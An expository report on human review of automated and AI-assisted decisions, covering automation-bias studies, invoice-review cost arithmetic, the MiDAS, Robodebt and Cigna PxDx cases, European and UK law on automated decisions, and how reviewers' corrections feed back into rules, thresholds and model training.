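An invoice form has a fixed set of fields, so it leaves less room for this kind of omission than a page of free text does. A clerk could still overlook a second invoice in the file, or a handwritten note that ten chairs were returned.

Levy and colleagues also found that correct suggestions helped. Participants accepted over 99 percent of the suggestions that were entirely right, while the median participant without suggestions found and correctly labelled only 86 percent of the same terms. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions, provided the chatbots were accurate.

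People accepted between 8 and 58 percent of the wrong labels, and skill at the task did not predict who would accept more. The person who accepted 58 percent had been more accurate than average in the first part, and the person who accepted 8 percent had found fewer terms than average. An office that picks its best typists as reviewers may therefore not get the people who are best at catching errors.

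### The suggested-codes test

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics planned a more direct test. Its survey of workplace injuries collects short accounts of incidents, such as a cleaner slipping on a wet floor, and coders assign each one standard codes for the occupation, the injury and its cause. Kaplan (2021) describes the plan in *Note to Reviewer*, although the file name suggests the document dates from April 2015. Software was already at least as accurate as the trained coders, who were right 54 to 82 percent of the time. The Bureau wanted to know whether showing coders the software's suggestions would make them more accurate or just make them agree with the software.

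In the planned experiment, online workers would each choose job titles for 24 fictional cases. One group would see suggested codes before choosing, a second would choose first and then see the suggestions and have a chance to change their answers, and a control group would see no suggestions. This design separates anchoring from ordinary use of advice, because people who choose first can't anchor on a suggestion they haven't yet seen. The experiment would also vary whether participants were told that the software was highly accurate or that it still made mistakes, and whether they saw probabilities, a ranking or neither.

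The Bureau does not appear to have published the result, but according to Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, it first used automatic coding only for review, then gradually let the software assign more codes by itself. Slides from the Bureau of Labor Statistics describe a search for the threshold at which a mixture of computer and human codes best matched expert answers. The search shows which cases to give to people, but not whether those people should see the computer's answer first.

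### When errors are rare

Reviewers encounter errors more often when they are sent only the doubtful invoices. Of the office's 10,000 invoices, 6 percent contain an error, compared with 30 percent of the 1,500 exceptions.

People will probably catch more errors in the smaller pile. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people watching for a signal detected it less reliably as it became rarer and the watch grew longer. Checking invoices is less monotonous than waiting for a signal, because a clerk has to decide something about each one, but a clerk who has just seen fifteen correct invoices could still check the sixteenth carelessly.

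Careful checking also saves more money when errors are common. If each error costs $40, a review saves an average of $9.60 among the exceptions and $1.92 in the full pile. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which one check takes three minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so checking every line is worthwhile once the error rate exceeds 4.5 percent. The paper then tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked more as the stated error rate rose, but not in the way the theory predicted. Human reviewers may respond differently.

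The experiments on people are less encouraging. In their emissions study, Beck and colleagues made the first three suggested figures all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how people handled the next seven. In Levy and colleagues' study, one group also received 21 wrong suggestions, for text that wasn't a proper medical term, but accepted wrong labels about as often as the others did. However, neither study compared a low error rate with a high one over a long session. Every participant in the emissions study had errors in four of the last seven tables.

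The exceptions may also be harder for people. *Coding Text Answers to Open-ended Questions* (He and Schonlau, 2021) compared the mistakes that software and human coders made on survey answers. They tended to go wrong on the same answers, and their mistakes were about as correlated as those of two human coders. If the same is true of invoices, the pages sent to clerks because the software was unsure will include many that confuse the clerks too.

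Errors are also rare within each exception. If a wrong invoice has one wrong field out of 20, only 1.5 percent of the fields in the pile are wrong. A clerk who reads every field will still spend most of the time confirming correct values.

A lower catch rate could cancel the benefit of reviewing everything. If the rate fell from 80 to 60 percent, 240 errors would remain each month, as many as now. The office could test for such a drop by hiding the same 50 known errors in two piles, one of about 170 invoices and one of about 830, and giving the piles to similar groups of clerks.

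### Time pressure

Earlier research links time pressure to over-reliance. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues in which anchoring grew stronger when people had less time to decide. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite work that connects automation bias with time pressure and complex tasks.

Evidence from the two studies of data entry is weaker because participants chose their own pace. In the emissions study, people spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each later one. Time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. Once the researchers allowed for differences between people, the slower ones caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Levy and colleagues found that their fastest participants tended to make more mistakes. Some accepted suggestions in less than a second, while one of the most careful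 took almost twice the median time. Careless people may work faster, so these figures don't show how many errors an office would prevent by giving every clerk more time.

### Child-welfare screeners and the loss of practice

The strongest evidence that people can resist a wrong output comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored each call's risk from 1 to 20. If the tool put the risk of a child's removal from home at 18 or more, it flagged the call for mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

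A software fault then caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, so some workers saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced. Workers investigated 66 percent of the calls that the tool flagged as mandatory, but 57 percent of those it flagged by mistake.

Workers did better when the displayed score was too low. They investigated almost 60 percent of the calls that showed a score of 11 to 15 but should have scored higher, compared with around 30 percent of the other calls in that range. The visits supported their judgement, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low and for 15 percent of the other investigated families in that range.

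The workers weren't simply ignoring the tool, since the share of the highest-risk calls they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent after it arrived. The study is also more convincing than an online task in one important respect, because the workers were trained staff making real decisions about children.

Two differences limit how far the study applies to invoices. The workers formed their own view from the call and the county's records, with the score as additional evidence, whereas an invoice reviewer usually starts with a completed answer and has to find a reason to change it. The workers could also rely on the county's records for the correct values of the inputs that the tool had miscalculated. They could therefore make a good decision without noticing that the score was wrong, and De-Arteaga and colleagues imply that they did not discover the fault. A clerk who corrects the same misread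 date every week without telling anyone would be in a similar position.

The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, but they can't tell from their data. The same worry applies to an office that automates its easy cases. Clerks learn the furniture supplier's usual bank account and prices by entering hundreds of its ordinary invoices. If they see only the exceptions, new clerks have less chance to learn these details, and experienced clerks may forget them. The office could preserve some of this knowledge by having each clerk process a few ordinary invoices every week from start to finish, without suggestions. It could then compare the results of new and long-serving staff to see whether skill is declining.

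### Four outcomes to measure

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes recording four outcomes of review.

| Outcome | Example | Invented office, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Error corrected | The reviewer changes $6,840 to $6,480 | 360 |
| Error accepted | The reviewer approves invoice number 1088 when the page shows 1083 | 90 |
| Correct result changed | The reviewer replaces the right invoice date with the delivery date | 0, by assumption |
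| Case left unresolved | The reviewer can't read the total and passes the invoice to a specialist | 0, by assumption |

In the other 1,050 cases, the reviewer confirms a correct result. The office also needs this count to calculate what share of correct results its reviewers change to wrong ones.

This share can be large when the rules are difficult. One of the emissions tables came with a correct figure, but only 21 percent of participants accepted it. To recognise it as correct, they had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity. If the office's reviewers changed a third of their correct invoices, they would create about as many errors as they fix.

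Some changes to the task reduce one kind of mistake but increase another. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer figures, so they accepted more errors but spoiled fewer correct results. Their overall accuracy was 68 percent, against 66 percent for the others, but a fuller analysis found no difference. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct them. That might help where missed errors do much more harm than needless changes, but these results don't show that it would improve overall accuracy.

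The study counted a wrong figure as caught when the participant marked it incorrect, even if the replacement was also wrong. An office should count such cases as accepted errors, because a wrong total still enters the ledger if a reviewer changes an incorrect $6,840 to $6,408 and that is also incorrect.

Unresolved cases can also distort the catch rate. Suppose a specialist settled 60 of the 360 errors that the office fixed. The reviewers themselves would then have corrected only 300 of 450 errors, or 67 percent, although they accepted no more errors than before. Reporting this rate alongside the office's overall rate of 80 percent would show how much the office depends on its specialist.

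A log of changes can't show what share of errors reviewers catch, because the number of corrections falls both when the software improves and when reviewers stop looking. To tell the difference, somebody has to check a sample of reviewed invoices without seeing what the reviewer decided. A sample of 100 exceptions would include about 30 that the software had misread. If reviewers had fixed 24 of those, the true catch rate could be between about 60 and 90 percent, so the office would need several months of samples to notice a moderate decline.

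### Showing the source and marking doubtful fields

Lonkar recommends showing the reviewer the extracted value, the exact text it came from, its place on the page and the result of any checks. This is sensible, but Lonkar offers no data on whether it helps. In the emissions study, the whole source table was on the screen next to the suggestion, and people still missed 18 percent of the wrong digits and 69 percent of the rule errors.

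A better display may save reviewers time without helping them catch more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. Their final design showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the design had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The extra confidence is a drawback if it leads people to stop looking sooner.

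For invoices, a highlighted passage should help most with wrong digits, because the reviewer can compare the extracted number with the highlighted one. If the software has mistaken the print date for the invoice date, the highlighted text will match the extracted value, so the reviewer needs to see the rest of the page to find the right date.

Marking doubtful fields could do more, by reducing the number of values to check. If an exception has at most one wrong field and the mark always falls on it, the reviewer can check one field with a 30 percent chance of error instead of 20 fields with a 1.5 percent chance each. Two experiments on such marks disagree. In one, Levy and colleagues added symbols marking labels as high- or low-confidence, which had no noticeable effect. But only five people saw the symbols, which appeared in a side panel, and participants admitted paying little attention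 to them.

Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, put the warning on the item itself. They asked 120 people to correct boxes that software had drawn around objects in street photographs. Half of them saw box borders coloured to show how certain the software was, from blue for certain to red for uncertain. This group's boxes overlapped the correct areas by 89.0 percent on average, compared with 88.3 percent for people without colours and 86.9 percent for the software alone. The group also took 7.2 percent less time than people without colours, although that difference was not significant in a stricter analysis. The colours made no significant difference on easy images.

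The gains were small, and finding the edge of a car is quite unlike reading an invoice. The more useful finding is that the colours changed where people directed their attention. Without colours, people tended to adjust boxes that were already good and leave the uncertain ones alone. With colours, they changed more of the uncertain boxes and fewer of the certain ones. This helps when the confidence scores are right. But if the software misreads a supplier's layout with a confidence of 0.99, a blue border would direct the reviewer away from the error. An office that marks fields should therefore measure how many errors its reviewers catch in the unmarked ones.

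### Blind entry and planted errors

In blind second entry, a clerk types a value from the page without seeing the software's version, so the clerk can't anchor on it. A program compares the two values, and another person settles any difference.

Blind entry misses an error when the clerk and the software make the same mistake, which He and Schonlau's results suggest sometimes happens. Suppose the office used blind entry for all its exceptions, and clerks repeated the software's wrong value on 5 percent of the 450 misread invoices. About 23 errors would get through instead of 90, assuming the second person always settles differences correctly. If a misleading layout raised that share to 20 percent, 90 errors would get through and the office would gain nothing. Clerks would also mistype some of the 1,050 invoices the software read correctly, and a 3 percent rate would add about 32 differences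 to settle.

Pre-filled values may save little time over blind entry on doubtful cases. In Levy and colleagues' study, a correct suggestion saved about two seconds compared with working from scratch, and a wrong one added about five. At those rates, suggestions save time only if fewer than about 29 percent are wrong. If the office can identify the doubtful field, about 30 percent of those values will be wrong, so typing them blind might take no longer than checking them. The times come from medical coding, where choosing a label takes more thought than typing a total, so the office would have to time its own clerks. It could try blind entry first on bank accounts and totals, where an error costs most.

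Planted errors might keep reviewers alert. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. When the defect immediately followed a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The numbers are small, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident, and seeing the previous round's results did not correct this.

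If a failure makes reviewers more attentive for only one case, an office would have to plant errors in a large share of its invoices to keep them alert. Thirty percent of the exceptions already contain an error, so adding a few more would probably make little difference. Levy and colleagues suggest telling people when they have accepted a planted error. This may work better than planting errors alone, but they did not test it.

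Planted errors are more clearly useful for measurement. Sixty planted invoices a month would cost $120 to review. If reviewers caught 48 of them, the 95 percent range for their catch rate on such errors would be about 68 to 88 percent. But the catch rate depends on the kind of error the office plants. At the rates in the emissions study, reviewers would catch 82 percent of the errors if all 60 were wrong digits, but only about 57 percent if half broke a rule instead.

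## What happens when human review is removed or is only nominal?

A reviewer's catch rate matters only if the reviewer examines the case and has the authority to change the answer. According to courts, officials or reporters, these conditions often weren't met in large systems run by two benefit agencies and a health insurer. Some failures were routing errors, in which a case that needed a person's judgement didn't get it, while others came from the rule itself, which a reviewer bound by it could not have fixed.

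### MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find and punish benefit fraud. Under state law, fraud requires an intentional falsehood, and agency staff had previously judged whether there was one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a contractor recommended automation to overcome the staff's reluctance to make fraud findings, which they considered too punitive.

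MiDAS compared benefit claims with the wages employers reported and sent the claimant a questionnaire if the two seemed to conflict. In one question, claimants chose from a list of reasons why they had felt entitled to benefits. Anyone who chose "I needed the money" got a fraud finding, even if they had denied any intent to deceive when answering the previous question. So did anyone who failed to reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. The software then sent the notices, added a penalty of up to four times the overpayment and, if the claimant did not pay, began seizing tax refunds.

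Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS checked claims going back six years, so it contacted people who had long since stopped claiming. It sent emails telling them to check their accounts, without mentioning fraud, and kept posting letters to addresses from which earlier ones had been returned. Treating an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud would be like an accounts office treating a missing goods receipt as proof that the supplier had cheated.

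The wage comparison had a separate flaw. Employers reported pay by the quarter, and if they didn't break it down by week, MiDAS spread it evenly over all 13 weeks. Someone who earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other nine, would be recorded as earning $400 every week, including the nine without work.

The agency later reviewed the fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

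| How the agency first decided the case | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The two groups contained different cases, so the 41-point gap doesn't measure how much the investigators helped. The later review also overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply, whatever the claimant had done. A reversal therefore meant the agency couldn't support its finding. In most reversed cases, the claimant had received too much money but hadn't meant to cheat.

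Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a higher and better-known figure, 93 percent, from an earlier review of only some of the cases. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) repeats that figure and adds that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people. But according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), about 40,000 people had cases under review, and many of the fraud findings stood.

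It is also unclear which fraud findings were made by computer and which by staff. The agency estimated that only 14.8 percent of all its fraud findings might have been automatic by the definition claimants used in a lawsuit, but in its own review it classed 64 percent of the unappealed findings as decided by computer. Staff could carry out nearly every step, and MiDAS recorded "batch" when the software moved a case along instead. In one claimant's file, an employee entered some old answers and opened the cases, and a "batch" step closed them about four hours later. One employee swore that she had decided those cases herself, and another testified that she saw no sign of automatic adjudication.

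When staff did decide a case, they used the same decision trees as the software. By May 2017, the agency had rechecked 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872. It attributed 72 percent of the reversals, or about a third of all the rechecked cases, to averaging quarterly wages, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. All other reasons, such as new information from the claimant, accounted for reversals in only 13 percent of the rechecked cases.

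The errors came to light through the people they harmed. Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a legal clinic for unemployed workers, noticed a jump in fraud cases soon after the launch. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the agency established more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average. Claimants sued in April 2015, and the agency switched off automatic fraud findings that August, 22 months after the launch. A court did not give final approval to a $20 million settlement until January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

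### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Department of Human Services had for years compared what benefit recipients declared with what their employers told the tax office. It treated a difference only as a reason to look further. Each year officers examined about 20,000 of the files most likely to contain an overpayment. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply details. This account comes from the overview by the royal commission that investigated what followed, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

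The replacement, now known as Robodebt, was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The department asked recipients to explain any difference online. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it or agreed with the tax office's total, the system divided their pay evenly across the fortnights in the period and raised a debt wherever the result was too high.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then had no work and claimed benefits for the other half. The annual total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student, who had truthfully declared no income in the second half, would appear to have hidden A$1,000 every fortnight. By law, entitlement depended on what a person actually received in each fortnight, so the annual average was the wrong basis for calculating it, even when every figure was correct.

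Averaging also shifted the burden of proof to recipients. Officers no longer needed evidence from an employer to establish a debt, so recipients had to produce evidence to disprove it. Some had to account for pay from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would reply online.

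Early warning signs appeared in the 2015 pilots, when only about 40 percent of people made contact. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the royal commission concluded that if the full scheme had the same contact rate, 60 percent of its reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. In a manual version that also ran in 2015, staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when nobody replied. In January 2017, an employee told a journalist that officers weren't allowed to check the system's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided.

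People with the power to stop Robodebt had grounds to do so before it began. Government lawyers advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Public criticism was loud by the end of 2016. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated but concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The commission made this finding on the civil standard of proof and judged there wasn't enough admissible evidence to prosecute.

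Robodebt ended in November 2019, more than four years after it started and two months after the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging broke the law. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) puts the unlawful debts at at least A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that.

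### PxDx at Cigna

PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), a claims system at the American health insurer Cigna, kept a doctor in the process. The software checks each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for the treatment, and flags any mismatch. Regulators told the news organisation ProPublica that an insurer's doctor is expected to examine records and use medical judgement before refusing such a claim.

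ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors signed off on refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records it cited, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes each.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. The company says PxDx is a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment, that it pays most of the claims it checks automatically, and that it doesn't deny anyone care because the review happens after treatment. The review doesn't prevent treatment, but a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill.

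The 1.2 seconds shows how brief the review was, but nobody has published an error rate for PxDx, so we don't know how often its refusals were wrong. If the list is sound and the codes are right, a quick refusal can be correct, though the doctor's signature adds nothing to it. The practice became public after more than a decade, through former employees, internal documents and a patient, himself a doctor, who fought a refused claim for a blood test.

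### Faults a reviewer could have fixed

Sorting the failures by cause shows how much a better review step could have achieved.

| Failure | Could a careful reviewer have fixed it while following the rules? |
|---|---|
| MiDAS wrote to an address that had already returned its letters | Yes, by finding another way to reach the claimant |
| MiDAS treated silence as intent to deceive | No, because staff used the same decision trees |
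| MiDAS spread wages over weeks without work | Only if the employer supplied weekly figures |
| Robodebt counted income twice because an employer's name didn't match | Yes, with permission to check the file |
| Robodebt averaged a year's pay when nobody replied | No, unless the officer could refuse to raise the debt |
| PxDx flagged a claim because of a wrong diagnosis code | Yes, by opening the patient's record |

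The cases with no reply involve both kinds of fault. Missing information is an ordinary reason to send a case to a person, who can call and ask for it. Michigan and Australia instead wrote rules that treated missing information as an answer, so nobody had the chance to resolve the exception. An accounts office does the same on a small scale when its software fills an empty currency field with US dollars.

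### Appeals

An appeal sends a finished case back to a person and can expose errors that every internal check has missed, but few people appeal. Claimants took 4,955 of Michigan's fraud findings from this period through appeals, about 7 percent of the total. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected about 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal.

People who appeal aren't typical, so the outcomes of their appeals are a poor estimate of the overall error rate. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites a state audit that found judges upheld only 8 percent of the MiDAS fraud findings appealed to them. When the agency reviewed findings that nobody had appealed, it upheld about 30 percent. Different people applied different standards in the two reviews, but claimants with stronger cases probably also appeal more often.

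Appeals also systematically miss some errors. Michigan gave claimants 30 days to appeal, and its notices didn't mention that claimants could appeal late if they had a good reason. Someone who had moved might miss the questionnaire, get a fraud finding for not replying, and then miss the notice of that finding because both were sent to the old address. The agency would have received no complaint from the people harmed by its mailing fault.

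A rise in appeals can still be a useful warning. In Michigan, the backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, as FOX 17 (2016) reported, four months before the agency switched off automatic findings. But an agency has to look for a common cause. Otherwise, it can cancel one person's debt after a successful appeal and keep applying the same rule to everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal questions and bring them to senior officials. It also wanted important first-instance rulings published.

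### Legal duties

European and British laws address nominal review directly, but mostly for decisions about individuals, so these laws matter more to an office that handles benefit applications or loans than to one that pays furniture suppliers.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

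The word "solely" in Article 22 seemed to let an organisation avoid the rule by adding a clerk to approve whatever the software produced. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had rejected a woman's loan application after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore still apply when a person gives the final approval, if the score in practice decides the outcome. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the article so that a company could use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

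Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias. High-risk systems include those that decide who gets public benefits or credit. A separate article requires the organisation using such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit. Software that only reads invoices would not normally count as high-risk.

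The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with rules that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act sets no minimum review time or level of authority for "meaningful" involvement, though ministers can make regulations about what qualifies. It also permits many more automated decisions than before, except those that use sensitive data such as health records. In return, organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, get a human to intervene and contest the outcome.

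Under any of these laws, having a doctor approve 50 refusals with one click would be a weak defence. The case is harder when an officer studies each file for an hour but must apply an unlawful formula, because the officer is really involved and the result is still wrong.

### Protection or legal cover?

The best argument for requiring human review is that staff can hesitate where software doesn't. Michigan's contractor recommended automation because employees were reluctant to call people frauds, and that reluctance had been protecting claimants. People can also enforce a duty of review. The Associated Press (2017) reported that in January 2017 a federal judge ordered Michigan to stop collecting money from people with MiDAS findings until staff had individually reviewed and affirmed those findings. By that August the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted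 in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summed up the message of Australia's royal commission as "There should have been a human in the loop".

Critics reply that the people in the loop at Robodebt in 2015 raised debts by the same method. The public-policy researcher Ben Green argued in 2022 that people generally can't do what oversight rules expect of them, so the rules make flawed systems look safe and shift the blame to front-line staff. There is some support for this from Michigan, where the agency returned fraud decisions to its employees and a lawyer for the claimants then told Metro Times that individuals were now applying many of the same abusive standards. He was arguing a case against the state, but the figures on averaged wages support the same conclusion.

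Safeguards that exist only on paper can also help an agency in court. In FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a federal appeals court granted two Michigan supervisors immunity from the remaining claims. It noted that the four claimants still in the case had been sent notices and had several levels of appeal before the state took any money. All four said they had never received the questionnaire or hadn't known it was there. The court held only that no earlier case had clearly established that the forms were unconstitutional, and didn't decide whether they were.

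The two sides are partly discussing different faults. A duty of individual review can fix bad routing, provided someone can check that the review took place. Michigan's "batch" entries and Cigna's internal timings made such checks possible. An organisation would find it harder to present a signature as a considered decision if it had to record how long each review took, what the reviewer opened and how often reviewers changed the outcome.

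Someone needs the power to suspend a bad rule for everyone. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australia's reforms protect individual rights better than before but do little about the structural causes of schemes like Robodebt. Two of the royal commission's proposals do reach beyond individual cases. It proposed publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them, and giving a public body the power to audit them. An outside expert who had the averaging formula could have found the flaw in Robodebt without seeing any recipient's file.

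## How are reviewers' corrections turned into changes in the system?

A reviewer who changes $6,840 to $6,480 fixes one invoice. Unless something else changes, the software may misread the supplier's next invoice in the same way, and the office will pay for the same correction again. The office can use corrections to change the system, but a correction that is good enough to get an invoice paid is often a poor example to learn from.

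### Corrections and training labels

Models learn from examples labeled with the right answer. UiPath's *Training high performing models*, a guide from a company that sells office automation software, explains why reviewers' corrections make incomplete labels. If the invoice number appears on all five pages, a reviewer confirms it only once, because payment requires nothing more. Someone preparing training data would mark it on every page, so the reviewer's version leaves 80 percent of the examples unmarked.

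The mistake may also lie outside the model. UiPath's model learns which words on the page are the total, while separate software recognises the characters. If the model found the right place but the recognition software misread 6,480 as 6,840, the model can't learn anything from the correction. UiPath says that in many cases most errors come from text recognition, inconsistent labels or the formatting of dates and numbers.

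A system can learn the wrong thing even from a complete and accurate correction. Suppose the chairs invoice is $400 over the order, and the buyer agrees to pay the extra because the supplier delivered over a holiday weekend. The reviewer is right to override the failed check, but a system that learned from this might accept higher prices from that supplier in future. Or suppose the supplier has changed its name and nobody has updated its record. The reviewer enters the old name for each invoice so that it matches the record and the supplier gets paid. A model trained on those corrections would learn to enter a name that isn't on the page, and would keep doing so after somebody fixed the record.

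*TellOnce* (2026) describes a system for correcting coding agents. The system tries to separate temporary exceptions, which affect only the current task, from lasting changes, which update a stored rule along with its scope, its conditions and the feedback behind it. An accounts office could get much of this information by asking reviewers to choose between "this invoice only" and "from now on".

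Reviewers train some products by doing their usual work. According to Sage Intacct's *Best practices to train AI for smarter automation*, its accounting software learns from transactions that users post or submit for approval, and retrains every 24 hours. In ABBYY's *Training via Manual Review*, saving a corrected document trains the system unless an administrator has turned training off.

### What a correction can change

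Retraining is only one possible response to a correction. The table lists the usual targets, from the narrowest to the widest, with typical speeds.

| What changes | How soon it acts | How far it spreads | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier record | At once | One supplier | Restore the old entry |
| Checking rule | Once somebody edits it | Every invoice the rule covers | Restore the old rule |
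| Prompt or stored example | On the next document | Every document that uses the prompt | Restore the earlier version |
| Memory of past cases | On the next case that seems similar | Hard to predict | Find the entry and delete or reword it |
| Threshold | Overnight, or at the next review | Every field or document type that shares it | Reset it |
| Model weights | After a day to several months | Everything the model reads | Return to a saved version |
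| Form or procedure | After weeks or months | Staff, and perhaps suppliers | Change it again and tell everyone |

A supplier record is the safest place to apply a correction because a mistake there affects only one supplier. In Sage Intacct, each record can hold a default account for that supplier's bills, which the software uses when its own prediction has low confidence.

Rules are easy to read and edit, but changing one can have side effects. *RuleChef* (2026) uses a language model to write rules that find items such as names and quantities in text. The quantity rule also matched case numbers like 1432/03, so the researchers told the system in one sentence to ignore them. They also wrote a one-sentence correction for each of two other rules, and the system repaired all three in 92 seconds. On a 0-to-100 measure that penalises both missed items and false matches, the score for quantities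 rose from 5.7 to 35.6. But the score for one of two types of item that nobody had criticised fell from 40.4 to 37.7.

A change to a rule can also change which cases reviewers see. In the invoice system of Gosmar and Zenezini, a field that passes the arithmetic and consistency checks gets a confidence score close to certainty. Loosening a check would therefore let more invoices skip review, including some that reviewers used to correct.

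Changes to a prompt can have effects their author did not intend. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) found that additions meant to improve a prompt made some measures better and others worse. The measures included correct formatting and how well instructions were followed.

A system with a memory of past cases can easily store a correction, but *Decision Context* (2026) argues that knowing when it applies is hard. Undoing a bad memory can also take some investigation. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), an agent learned to keep requesting pages of results until one contained fewer results than the page limit. It assumed a limit of 20, but the real default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task that it could do without the lesson. The lesson looked reliable because the agent had derived it many times, and the system could not recognise it as harmful.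 The researchers had to reword the lesson by hand.

Software can adjust its thresholds automatically, using results that people have checked. In Hyperscience's *Transcription Accuracy and Automation*, the customer sets an accuracy target and the software recalculates the thresholds every night. For documents whose layout varies, such as invoices, it needs at least 2,000 checked text fields, equivalent to 100 invoices with 20 such fields each. People do these checks after the software has finished the case, and Hyperscience's *What is Quality Assurance?* warns that finding an error then doesn't change the original output. An office could therefore find a wrong invoice total, use it to improve the thresholds, and still pay the wrong amount.

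Retraining the weights affects every supplier, so UiPath recommends limiting the reviewers' corrections used for training. An office that has carefully labelled 500 pages should add at most 1,000 to 1,500 pages from review, chosen at random. After that, it should add only the suppliers or documents with major failures. At one page each, the invented office's 1,500 exceptions would reach the 1,500-page limit in a month. UiPath also advises keeping any single supplier below 20 percent of the training data, because the model can become too specialised in that supplier's invoices and get worse at the others. Each round of training should use all the data collected so far and start from UiPath's original model, not from the previous round's version.

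Sometimes reviewers keep correcting a field because its definition is unclear. An invoice may show one order number at the top or a different one on each line, and UiPath recommends separate fields for the two. It also recommends separate fields for the supplier's name and the name of the company that receives the payment. Separate fields can fix a problem that more training on ambiguous labels would not, but the office would have to change its review screens, checks and old labels.

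One correction can lead to several of these changes. Wang and colleagues use inspection records to update labelling guidelines, prompts, thresholds and the rules for combining results from different models. If an office changes all of them at once, it will have trouble telling which change helped and which caused a new error.

### UiPath keeps corrections out of training

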